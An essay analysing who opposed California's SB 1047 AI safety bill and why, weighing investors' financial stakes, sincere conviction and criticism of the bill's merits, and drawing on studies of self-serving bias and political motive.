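A venture fund can lose only the money it invested, while its possible gains have no limit. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten startups. Seven fail, two return the original $10 million, and one becomes so valuable that the fund's 10 percent share is worth $300 million. The fund has turned $100 million into $320 million, almost all of it from one company. If a law lowered that company's value by a tenth, the fund would lose $30 million, as much as it lost on three of the failures. Investors therefore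 have good reason to worry about laws that apply only to very successful companies, even if most of their startups will never grow large enough for those laws to apply.

Suppose the successful startup can release a powerful model carefully or quickly. A careful release leaves the fund's share worth $300 million. A quick one makes it worth $400 million, but carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that bankrupts the company and does $200 billion of damage to other people. On average, the fund's share is worth $396 million after a quick release, $96 million more than after a careful one. All the shareholders together gain an average of $960 million. The public's expected loss is $2 billion, and if the accident happened, victims could recover very little of the $200 billion from a bankrupt company that had been worth $4 billion.

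The calculation leaves out the benefits to customers of getting the model sooner. Someone who shares Andreessen's view that innovators keep only a small part of the value they create might think those benefits outweigh the danger. But the fund gains from the quick release either way, so it has a financial reason to prefer the optimistic answer. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in Lawfare that developers who do not pay for the harm they cause pass the risk on to everyone else and, as a result, will tend to produce less valuable innovations.

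Shareholders of any company have limited liability, so this problem extends beyond AI and venture capital. It matters more for a venture fund because the fund spreads its money across many companies. A founder whose whole fortune is in one startup has more reason than the fund to avoid bankrupting it.

The same reasoning suggests that investors should object more to rules requiring precautions than to liability for damages. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. Spending $50 million on safety lowers the risk to 0.5 percent, and spending $200 million lowers it to 0.1 percent. The extra $150 million would save the public $800 million on average, but it would save the developer only $20 million, because the company cannot lose more than it owns. If the company were liable for every accident regardless of how careful it had been,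 it would spend only the $50 million.

A standard of reasonable care gives a developer a better reason to spend money on precautions, since a court may decide that a careful developer owes nothing. SB 1047 used that standard and added duties that applied before any accident, so it would have pushed developers to pay for precautions that benefited the public more than their shareholders. This is a strong reason to expect investors to oppose such a bill. They could care about preventing disaster and still oppose it because they gave more weight to costs in their own accounts.

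### Which a16z companies the bill could have covered

The firm does not publish the size of its stakes, but its best-known AI investments around the time of the bill included:

- OpenAI, in which a16z bought shares in 2023. It was almost certain to train a covered model.
- xAI, which a16z backed in May 2024. That summer xAI was assembling a cluster of about 100,000 chips in Memphis. At 40 percent of full speed, the cluster could reach 10^26 operations in about a month, and renting the same computing at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $140 million. The company was therefore about to qualify.
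- Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist. It raised $1 billion from a16z and others in September 2024, enough to pay for a covered model if it chose to train one.
- Mistral AI, a French developer of open-weight models. Its models were still well below the cost threshold, but it might have reached it within a few years.
- Databricks, a data company whose own language model of March 2024 cost about $10 million to train, a tenth of the threshold.
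- Character.AI, whose founders left for Google on the day a16z sent its letter. It had little prospect of training a covered model after that.
- Cursor and the voice company ElevenLabs. Cursor relied mainly on other companies' models and ElevenLabs trained small, specialized ones, so neither was likely to qualify.

Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, which was about to train covered models of its own.

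Perhaps three or four of nearly 100 AI companies could have come under the bill within a couple of years. In its letter, a16z described a much wider reach, writing that several of its startups had received "well over $100 million" to fund training. But the threshold applied to spending on computing for a single model, and a startup that raises $100 million also has to pay its staff and train more than one model. The letter's footnotes named three models that had passed, or probably passed, the lower threshold for fine-tuning, and they belonged to Google, Meta and OpenAI.

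NVCA, the venture capital industry's trade group, counted more than 4,200 Californian AI startups that had raised $159 billion since 2020, an average of about $38 million. Most of them could not have trained a covered model even if they had spent all their money on computing.

The firm replied that the computing used to train leading models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a startup using a hundredth of the threshold would reach it in a little over three years. But to be covered, it would also have had to spend more than $100 million at market prices, and by then it would hardly have been a small company.

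### Whether the stakes match the effort

If so few of a16z's companies were near the threshold, commercial interest alone would probably have led to a quieter campaign than the one it ran. Most of its startups could have ignored the bill. xAI was the only covered developer in its portfolio whose owner publicly supported the bill, and that owner, Elon Musk, presumably understood what it would cost him.

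But the 2024 campaign was also cheap. Wiener complained in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (July 1, 2024) about letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website. If a16z had only $10 billion in AI and expected the bill to lower the value of that stake by half a percent, it stood to lose $50 million, far more than such things cost, so even a small threat to a large portfolio can justify a lot of lobbying.

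The commercial explanation fits less well with the fact that every other AI investor would have shared the benefits of defeating SB 1047. A firm that cared only about returns could have left the work to its trade association, which was already lobbying against the bill. Perhaps a16z believed in the cause, or perhaps the publicity was good for business. Fortune (2026) described deliberate brand-building as one of the ways the firm made its name, and a founder choosing between investors might well prefer one that fights for startups in public. Y Combinator, which takes shares in hundreds of very young companies, had the same reason to support startups publicly.

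Investors' behavior gives little sign that they expected SB 1047 to be ruinous. According to NVCA, Californian AI startups had raised $31 billion in 2024 by early August, while the bill was moving through the legislature, almost as much as in an average full year from 2020 to 2023. The investment in Safe Superintelligence, which has an office in Palo Alto, became public after the legislature passed the bill and before Newsom vetoed it. Investors may have been counting on a veto, or enthusiasm for AI may have hidden a smaller effect. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to compare funding for firms near the bill's threshold with funding for other AI startups before and after the veto, but very few firms were near the threshold.

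Commercial interest explains the large developers' opposition more easily than a16z's. Google, Meta and OpenAI would have had to do the testing, pay the auditors and defend the lawsuits themselves, and Google and Meta were rich enough for victims to collect very large damages from them. The commercial case for a16z depends on less direct costs: more expensive models for its startups, lower exit prices and similar laws in other states. These could have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but they were uncertain, and an investor's estimate would have depended on how harmful he already believed regulation to be.

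## When the objection was to the bill itself

Professors, graduate students and Democratic members of Congress also opposed SB 1047. Most had no AI company to protect and no record of calling for faster AI whatever the risks. Many said they wanted AI regulated but thought this bill would do it badly.

The best-known critic was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*, Li (2024) predicted that the bill would hurt startups, universities and open-source developers. Students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty from seven University of California campuses signed a statement against the bill, and CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, quoted the statement in its own campaign. Researchers at Caltech wrote a separate letter. On August 15, eight of California's House Democrats, including Zoe Lofgren and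 Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill. Government Technology quoted them as saying it offered "very little public safety benefit".

### Models or their uses

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who helped develop the way companies now train language models, made the most detailed technical case. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) distinguished releasing a model (giving other people its weights and code) from deploying it (running it in a system that affects something). Howard argued that only deployed systems cause harm, because a model's weights are a list of numbers that do nothing until someone runs them. He concluded that a law should cover deployment, including a company's internal use, but not release. OpenAI and Google mostly deploy their best models without releasing them, so he expected rules on release to fall on open-source developers. His earlier submission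 to the bill's drafters, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024), compared a model to a web browser or a word processor, whose maker cannot ensure that nobody misuses it.

Howard's conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that weights on a disk hurt nobody, because once a developer publishes them, no regulator can supervise everyone who runs them. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, asked what a law on uses would achieve if al-Qaeda fine-tuned a Meta model for terrorism, since al-Qaeda would be unlikely to follow California regulations. Howard's approach would work well for a hospital or a bank, which a regulator can find and fine, but it is weakest against the attackers SB 1047 was mainly about. The comparison with a word processor also assumes that a model won't teach its user about viruses, which is what the bill required developers to find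 out.

### Size as a measure of danger

Li called the bill's threshold arbitrary. It was based on the computing power and cost of training, which don't measure how dangerous a model is. A small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a huge one that writes advertisements.

The bill's supporters used size to decide which developers had to test their models, which didn't require size to equal danger. They reasoned that a very large new model is the most likely to have an ability nobody has seen before, and that its developer can afford to test for it. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Li's worry about small companies by pointing out that a firm able to spend $100 million on training is not "little tech." Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold, and feared only that more public funding might one day push them over it.

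The threshold would have become less effective over time. As training gets cheaper, an ability that first appears in a $100 million model will later appear in far cheaper models that the bill would not have covered. The bill could have given early warning of a danger, but it would not have contained it for long. But that is a reason to add rules for smaller models, which few of the bill's critics wanted.

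Two House Democrats, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, objected to the bill's narrowness for a different reason. In a letter to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the California Assembly, they warned that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms could influence the regulators and entrench their own power (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). According to Astral Codex Ten, the opposition of OpenAI, Meta and Google disproved the idea that the bill was a plot by big companies. Their opposition did make a plot unlikely, but a company can fight a regulation and still capture the regulator later.

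### Responsibility for open weights

The most serious objection concerned open weights. Accountable AI's commentary *SB 1047* took it seriously, though it was impatient with critics who ignored the $100 million threshold. The objection rests on three claims: anyone can cheaply change a published model, the original developer can neither foresee nor stop the changes, and a developer who may be liable for them will stop publishing.

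Howard illustrated the first with Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese open-weight model that answered questions about Taiwan and Xinjiang as the Chinese government would. Other developers fine-tuned it for roughly 0.03 percent of the original training time, and the new version described Taiwan as a sovereign state and discussed the detention of Uyghurs. For a model that cost $100 million to train, 0.03 percent is $30,000. That is far below the bill's $10 million floor for fine-tuning, so the original developer would have remained responsible for nearly all such changes.

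But cheap fine-tuning is also the reason supporters wanted developers to test models before publishing them. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to predict every use. A developer could have tried to remove its own model's safeguards, tested how dangerous the result was, and published the weights if the risk was reasonable. In *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to make child pornography. Its terms of use forbade this, but nobody could withdraw the model. He expected compliance to be demanding for open models far more advanced than those of 2024, and he thought a democratic process should decide which risks were acceptable. The bill could therefore have kept some very capable models closed, as its critics said, but Bengio saw this as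 part of its purpose.

Lofgren argued against restricting open weights by citing a July 2024 report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency. The report advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for now. The agency based this advice on the models that existed then, but SB 1047 would have applied mostly to larger models that nobody had released.

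Li and Lofgren were also wrong about what the bill required. Both wrote that it would force developers to put a "kill switch" in their models, and that nobody would build a product on a model its developer could turn off. But the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control. Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that Wiener presented this limit as an answer to concerns from the open-source community. Lofgren had dropped the kill switch argument by August 19, when she and Eshoo wrote to Rivas. Their letter instead made the much better argument that the bill would encourage developers to keep their models closed.

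### Tests without agreed standards

In an August 7 letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Lofgren argued that the science of AI safety was too young to support the bill. Developers would have to judge whether a model could cause a critical harm, but there was no standard way to measure that. They would have to rely on tests of unknown reliability and then answer for the results in court. The University of California statement went further and called risk forecasting and the assessment of models' capabilities unscientific.

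In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) replied that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had just issued a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models, and that the largest developers had already promised, to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, to run such tests. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they waited until the standards were completely clear.

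The promises are a strong point in Wiener's favor, because a company that has told governments it will test for dangerous abilities can't easily maintain that no meaningful test exists. Still, a company breaks no law if its voluntary test misses something, whereas under SB 1047 a court could have decided that the test wasn't good enough. In a comment on *Open Letter*, a petition for a veto, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted that nobody would risk trying a new safety method, because the safest defense in court would be to do what every other developer did. This could well have happened, since courts do treat common practice in an industry as evidence of reasonable care, but ordinary negligence law already gives developers the same incentive.

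One of the supporters' weaker replies came from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024). *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* argued that if the risks were really science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But a company pays for tests and audits whether or not there is any danger.

Lofgren also complained that the bill dealt with hypothetical disasters and ignored harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and fake sexual images. Wiener answered that California passes laws one subject at a time. The legislature had begun the session with more than 50 AI bills, about 30 were still under consideration, and several covered the harms she had listed. He added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were also fighting those bills.

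### Sacramento or Washington

Lofgren and Eshoo had defended California's privacy and clean-air rules against federal preemption, but they thought AI was different because its dangers cross borders and only the federal government can negotiate with other countries. They also doubted that a state law could stop an attacker from using a model to build a weapon. If California restricted a model's release, someone could release it elsewhere and Californians could download it. They preferred federal controls on the physical materials and equipment an attacker would need.

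A company that moved to Texas would still have been subject to the bill if it did business in California, but a foreign developer could have avoided the state altogether. In June 2024 Howard judged two Chinese open models to be generally stronger than Meta's best, although neither was large enough for the bill to cover. Controls on laboratory equipment would help no matter which model an attacker used, but they do nothing about cyberattacks, and a government could both control equipment and regulate models.

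The bill's supporters mostly agreed that a federal law would be better, but pointed out that none existed. Wiener wrote that Congress had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks, apart from banning TikTok. In *Setting the Record Straight*, written for Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, Gandhi expressed surprise that members of a gridlocked Congress would obstruct a state. After the veto, Lofgren said in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance," but two years later Congress was still circulating drafts.

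### What the critics had at stake

Li had the most obvious financial tie. Fortune (2024) reported that her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, and Astral Codex Ten quoted a report that a16z had backed it. Her op-ed mentioned neither the company nor its investors. The bill would probably not have covered World Labs soon, because the company was unlikely to spend almost half of that money on training one model.

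The funding of Li's company is no reason to doubt claims that anyone can check against the bill. She was wrong about the kill switch and right that the threshold did not account for what a model could do. The funding matters more for her forecast that developers would "pull back," because readers had to trust her judgment. But she had spent the previous year urging President Biden to invest in AI research and education, so she did not invent her concern for universities to oppose this bill. Marcus, who disputed most of her op-ed, was sure that she had written it in good faith.

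The petition for a veto is weaker evidence of independent opposition. It listed its first signatory, Ion Stoica, as a professor at Berkeley, but he and the third signatory, Matei Zaharia, were also co-founders of Databricks, a company in a16z's portfolio that helps customers build on open models. Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, although he was also Meta's chief AI scientist. Most of the 228 entries came from founders, executives and engineers, and they included Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, and partners at a16z.

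Howard was open about running Answer.AI, a small research lab that the venture firm Decibel had funded with $10 million. The lab could not have trained a covered model, but it would have suffered if Meta had stopped publishing its weights. The university students had no investors, but their interest was similar because they needed open models for their research. Relying on open models gave them a reason to oppose the bill, and it also meant they knew better than most people how much harm losing those models would do.

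Khanna and Lofgren represented Silicon Valley, where technology companies employ many voters and their executives donate to campaigns. Eshoo was about to retire, so she had less to gain from pleasing voters or donors. Khanna told SiliconANGLE (2024) that he agreed "wholeheartedly" on the need for legislation but expected this bill to be ineffective. Nancy Pelosi called it "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed." Astral Codex Ten speculated about her friendships with technology investors, her own AI holdings and the possibility that her daughter would run against Wiener for her seat. Pelosi told KQED that her position had nothing to do with elections, and Astral Codex Ten offered no evidence that it did. The bill's supporters had connections too, and a note beneath Bengio's op-ed disclosed that Wiener's office had helped to arrange it.

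### Newsom's veto message

Much of the veto message reads like an argument for an AI safety law. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He called for safety protocols and "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He explicitly disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve or no role for the state, which put him closer to Wiener than to Lofgren on those points.

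He objected to the bill's use of model size to decide what to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. The bill also imposed strict standards on large models even when they performed the most basic functions. He wanted legislators to consider whether an AI system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and to base the rules on evidence about how the technology was developing.

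Those questions suit software that diagnoses patients or approves loans. They are much less useful against a terrorist with a general-purpose model, because that danger depends on what the model can do and very little on how its owner meant it to be used. A model that suggests recipes may also be able to help with a pathogen, which is why the bill required tests of the whole model before release. Astral Codex Ten objected that nobody on either side had wanted stricter rules for small models. This was a little unfair to Newsom, because his argument also implied lighter rules for large models doing harmless work, which many people did want. But if he was worried about false security, he could have signed the bill and asked for another one covering small models.

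Newsom did not mention startups, China, developers' liability or open-weight models, all of which were prominent in the campaign against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz had warned in its letter about foreign competitors and America's ability to lead, but Newsom referred to innovation only in general terms. Perhaps the investors' arguments did not persuade him, or he preferred not to repeat them in public. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, pointed to Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and who apparently lobbied for the veto. The blog did not show that Conway changed Newsom's decision. On the day of the veto, Newsom also named Li to help develop new guardrails, so he evidently gave weight to at least one academic critic.

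### How much the merits explain

People who object to a bill on its merits should be able to describe one they would accept, and several of these critics did. Howard suggested rewriting the definitions to cover deployed systems. Lofgren and Eshoo supported the bill's whistleblower protections, public reporting and planned public computing cluster. Dean Ball, one of the bill's most persistent critics, recalled in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that he had already argued for reporting requirements on frontier models. After the veto he proposed separate measures on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. Li offered to work with Wiener but, as Marcus complained, suggested nothing specific about weapons or cyberattacks.

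In 2025 a group of AI scholars endorsed SB 813, a California bill on voluntary testing, in Fathom's *Open Letter*. *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*, a news item posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reported that opponents of SB 1047, the previous year's broader bill, were among the supporters of such milder proposals. This is some evidence that their objections to SB 1047 were sincere, although supporting a voluntary scheme is easy and does not show that they would have accepted binding duties.

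Objections on the merits explain the academics' opposition well and the House Democrats' fairly well. They could also have influenced people at a16z, OpenAI or Meta, since a person with money at stake can still notice a badly drafted clause. But they don't explain how much those companies and their investors later spent. Someone who thinks a threshold is in the wrong place can write an op-ed or propose an amendment, as Li and Howard did. After SB 1047 was vetoed, its faults were no reason to put large sums into election campaigns or to seek a federal ban on enforcing almost every kind of state AI law.

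## How to tell conviction from interest

Conviction and commercial interest can each explain why opponents of state AI laws kept spending after SB 1047 was vetoed. The two are hard to separate because investors buy what they believe in. Someone who expects AI to make humanity much richer will probably invest in AI companies, and will then have both ideological and financial reasons to oppose a bill that would slow those companies down.

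The belief may have led to the investment, or the investment may have encouraged the belief. Something else, such as an optimistic temperament or a youth spent writing software, may have produced both. The order of events often doesn't show which explanation is right. Andreessen, for example, co-founded the browser company Netscape in 1994, so he has had money in technology for as long as he has been a public enthusiast for it.

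### Overdetermination and motivated belief

Philosophers call an event overdetermined when it has two or more causes, each of which would have been enough alone. Suppose an investor expects a bill to cost his fund $50 million and also thinks that slowing AI will lead to deaths. Suppose too that he would have fought the bill for either reason alone. He would then still have fought it if he had only sold his shares or only changed his mind about AI, so neither reason can be singled out as the real one.

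Another investor might need both motives to fight the bill. Conviction might lead her to oppose it, and the money at stake might lead her to hire lobbyists rather than just complain. It therefore helps to ask separately why people took a side and why they put so much effort into it.

A motivated belief is one that a person holds sincerely, but partly because it is comfortable or profitable. A smoker who looks hard for flaws in every study of lung cancer, but accepts a reassuring article at once, may honestly conclude that doctors exaggerate the danger. The founder of an AI startup could likewise look hard for flaws in a report that warns about AI and biological weapons, and quickly accept one that plays down the risk.

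A founder's sincere belief that an AI safety bill is harmful can reflect either conviction or commercial interest. It counts as conviction if the founder would keep it after selling the company, and as commercial interest if it would fade.

### How a stake can produce a sincere belief

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues tested whether a stake could change what people believed even when they were paid to be accurate. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture slides by the MIT economist David Autor (2006), describes the design. Two participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before they bargained, each guessed how much a judge who had read the same papers had awarded. The judge had awarded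 $30,560, and participants earned a small bonus if they guessed within $5,000 of that figure.

The pair then had half an hour to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's figure applied. The researchers converted these sums into small amounts of real money, so both players gained from guessing accurately and settling early.

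*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that the motorcyclists' guesses in these experiments were, on average, almost twice as high as the drivers'. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were much more likely to end up in a costly dispute.

That pattern alone doesn't show that the stake caused the disagreement, so in a version published in 1995, the researchers told some participants their role before they read the testimony and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Those who read the same evidence already knowing what they stood to win or lose settled less often. The experiment avoids the difficulty with investors, who choose their own stakes, because no participant had chosen to be the motorcyclist.

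The effect may be smaller than it first appeared. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and one statistical analysis favored no effect. The researchers still judged the replication a success. They traced the failed settlements to participants giving too much weight to the legal arguments on their own side.

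Babcock and colleagues also tested a remedy. They put business students into 49 pairs and asked the members of 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Warning people about self-serving bias did not reduce it. Babcock and colleagues reported that participants who learned about the bias expected it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune. An investor who sees self-interest in AI safety groups but not in his own firm may be making the same mistake, and so may a safety researcher whose salary depends on public concern about AI.

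Experience doesn't seem to protect people either. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a similar bias among Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards, which negotiate for real money. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting problems, telling half to imagine that the company had hired them and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, against 21 percent for the others. Nobody paid them to favor the company, and they had signed a consent form with the words "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

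In further experiments, Moore and colleagues had people act as agents for the buyer or seller of a company. The agents gave one valuation in public, where they had a reason to favor their client, and another in private, where they earned extra money for coming close to neutral experts' estimate. The private valuations also favored the client, so the researchers concluded that the agents believed what they had said in public.

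These experiments make it quite likely that money affected some people's honest judgment of SB 1047. The evidence about AI risk is far more ambiguous than a file on a road accident, and nothing like a judge's award will soon show who was right. But the experiments measured shifts in a single estimate, such as damages or a company's value, so they don't show that a financial stake can create a whole philosophy like the one in Andreessen's manifesto. They also describe averages, so they can't establish that any particular investor's belief was shaped by money.

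### Ideology and interest in Senate votes

Political scientists have faced the same problem with legislators, who may vote from belief or to please the interests that keep them in office. In 1984 the economists Joseph Kalt and Mark Zupan tried to separate these motives statistically, using US senators' votes on rules for strip-mining coal. In outline, the method that Coates explains in *Legislative voting and the economic theory of politics* works like this:

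1. Measure each senator's ideology by the score that an interest group gives for his or her voting record.
2. Predict that score from the characteristics of the senator's state, such as its industries.
3. Treat whatever the prediction misses as the senator's personal ideology.
4. Check whether this remainder helps to explain votes on the bill in question.

If a state's characteristics predict an environmental score of 30 out of 100 and its senator scores 60, the extra 30 points count as personal ideology. If senators only represented their states' economic interests, this difference would not help explain their votes. Kalt and Zupan found that it did, and studies using the same approach kept getting that result.

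The political scientists John Jackson and John Kingdon objected that the remainder contains everything the researchers failed to measure. Suppose a mine owner raises money for a senator and thereby influences the senator's votes against strip-mining rules and several other environmental bills. Researchers who don't know about the donor will record his influence as the senator's ideology. Jackson and Kingdon concluded, according to Coates, that the method exaggerates ideology and understates economic motives. They thought that leaving ideology out would also distort the results, and doubted that anyone could estimate such models meaningfully. Keith Krehbiel, another political scientist, later argued that the bias in the scores was small.

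a16z's opposition to strict rules for cryptocurrency and biotechnology is weak evidence of principle, because the firm invests in those industries too.

Coates proposed considering how much people risk by acting independently. A senator with a safe seat can ignore voters' interests without risking defeat, unlike one in a close race. Similarly, a founder who controls his company, as Elon Musk controls xAI, has more freedom to follow his beliefs at its expense than a venture partner who manages other people's money. A controlling founder's support for a bill that would cost his company money is fairly good evidence of belief, and much better evidence than a venture firm's opposition to a bill that would cost it money.

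### Bootleggers and Baptists

Opponents of AI regulation applied their own theory of mixed motives to people who supported regulation. The theory came from the economist Bruce Yandle, who began reviewing proposed federal regulations for the government in 1976. He expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but found that some were afraid he would succeed. His 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this with the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they make money when their legal competitors are closed. The Baptists' moral argument gives politicians a way to defend the laws in public.

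Andreessen applied the theory of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his June 2023 essay. In his account, the Baptists were people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if regulation protected their companies from startups and open-source competitors. He added that people paid by universities, think tanks or activist groups to criticize AI were probably bootleggers too. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, citing the banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, after which the largest banks grew even larger.

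His warning about regulatory capture was reasonable in general, but it doesn't fit SB 1047 well, since most of the largest developers opposed the bill. As for his remark about paid critics, if taking money for a cause makes someone a bootlegger, then a venture capitalist who campaigns against regulation is one too. A salary does give a researcher a reason to exaggerate, but people who already worry about AI are the most likely to apply for the job. Investors are hard to judge for the same reason, because their beliefs and financial interests are also mixed together.

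Yandle was trying to explain why some inefficient regulations pass and survive. His theory can't show whether a bill is good, because a law can be wise even if bootleggers like it. It describes separate groups that happen to want the same law. The campaign against SB 1047 included such groups, among them professors with no AI company and investors with stakes in many. But the theory doesn't cover one person who may be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle himself called the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

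### What technology founders believed in 2017

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) provide the most direct evidence on whether people in the technology industry dislike regulation on principle, in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. They suspected that an industry attracts people with a particular outlook, who then share political views that go beyond the industry's financial interests. In February 2017 they contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, and 691 replied, most of them millionaires. They also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

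The founders' views were unusual for rich people. About 75 percent had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, 83 percent favored higher taxes on people earning more than $1 million a year, and 82 percent supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. Yet 82 percent also wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 70 percent thought it should not regulate Uber as strictly as taxis. Asked to choose among four combinations of views, 60 percent of founders chose taxing the wealthy to fund social programs while regulating business lightly. Only 35 percent of Democratic donors, 21 percent of Republican donors and 30 percent of millionaires in the general public chose it.

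People who cared only about their own money would probably have opposed the taxes too. But a self-interested founder could still mind regulation much more, because a tax takes part of a founder's income, while a regulation can destroy the whole company.

To separate principle from interest, the researchers asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among the founders, 93 percent thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96 percent thought the florists' was. Among the general public, 43 percent of Democrats and 51 percent of Republicans thought Uber's pricing was fair, and most people in both parties thought the florists' was unfair. Technology founders don't profit from higher flower prices, so they were evidently applying a general belief about markets.

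A second experiment dealt with regulation directly. Participants gave their opinion of the statement "Government regulation of business does more harm than good", but for some of them the researchers replaced "business" with a particular industry. On a scale from 1 to 4, where higher numbers mean more agreement, the average answers were:

| | Founders | Democratic donors | Democrats in the public |
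|---|---|---|---|
| Business in general | 2.61 | 1.67 | 2.58 |
| Technology | 2.89 | 2.13 | 2.77 |
| Finance | 2.11 | 1.35 | 2.38 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.48 |

Broockman and colleagues found that founders became more hostile to regulation when the question mentioned technology, but so did Democrats with no stake in the industry. The difference between the two groups' reactions was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers took this as a sign that founders weren't simply protecting their own companies.

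Part of the same data fits the commercial explanation better. Founders were no more hostile than ordinary Democrats to regulating business in general, and they were less hostile to regulating banks or drug companies. Technology was the only industry where founders viewed regulation noticeably less favorably than ordinary Democrats did, and even there the gap was small.

Answers to another set of questions more clearly supported the idea of a general principle. The researchers asked whether regulation should increase or decrease in six areas. On a scale from 0 to 1, founders were 0.083 points more opposed than Democrats to regulating finance, health insurance, and oil and gas. The gap was almost the same, 0.095 points, for drones, self-driving cars and internet data. Nearly as many founders wanted to reduce the influence of public-sector unions (72 percent) as of private-sector unions (76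 percent), even though public-sector unions don't bargain with technology companies.

If people bring these beliefs into the industry with them, future founders should hold them before they own a company. In March 2018 the researchers surveyed computer science and biology majors at Stanford, which produces more founders of technology companies than any other American university. Fifty-seven percent of the computer science majors favored light regulation combined with taxes on the wealthy, close to the founders' 60 percent, compared with 39 percent of the biology majors. The computer science majors also agreed with the founders about Uber and florists.

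On labor unions, however, the computer science students resembled other Democrats. Founders may have come to dislike unions by running companies, so that view may reflect experience or interest. The students may also have been thinking of their future careers, as the researchers acknowledged. But they did not oppose taxes on the rich, which students protecting their future wealth should have done.

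This is good evidence that many people in technology sincerely distrust regulation for reasons beyond money, but much weaker evidence about AI safety bills. The researchers surveyed founders, not venture investors, more than five years before ChatGPT's release, and asked nothing about AI bills or catastrophic risk. A person can think florists should set their own prices and still want tests on a product that might kill strangers. An outlook that most founders share also can't explain why AI founders disagreed about SB 1047, which Musk supported and Anthropic's leaders came close to endorsing.

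### Six tests

Nobody can observe a motive directly, so the best approach is to look for situations where conviction, commercial interest and objections on the merits would lead to different behavior. An observation is useful only to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than another.

One change of position can be stronger evidence of motive than many press releases, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose an observer initially considers conviction and interest equally likely, and a venture firm then warns that a bill will hurt startups. If a firm would do this 80 percent of the time when motivated by interest and 60 percent of the time when motivated by conviction, the warning moves the odds only from even to 4 to 3 in favor of interest. Now suppose a company drops its opposition soon after its financial stake disappears. If that would happen 50 percent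 of the time under interest but only 5 percent of the time under conviction, the odds move from even to 10 to 1 in favor of interest.

| Test | Conviction | Commercial interest | Objection on the merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of public arguments | General claims about progress and freedom, made to every audience, even when they are unpopular | Arguments chosen to suit the audience, with errors that consistently overstate the bill's cost | Accurate criticism of particular clauses, with suggested amendments |
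| Firms with like stakes | Different positions, depending on what their leaders believe | Similar positions | Different positions that follow from stated disagreements about the text |
| A change of stake over time | The same position as before | A new position that suits the new stake | The same position unless the bill or the evidence changes |
| Milder bills | Continued opposition if the bill would slow AI or invite further regulation | Less opposition as the cost falls, and possibly support for a cheap bill that prevents a stricter one | Support once the bill's faults are gone |
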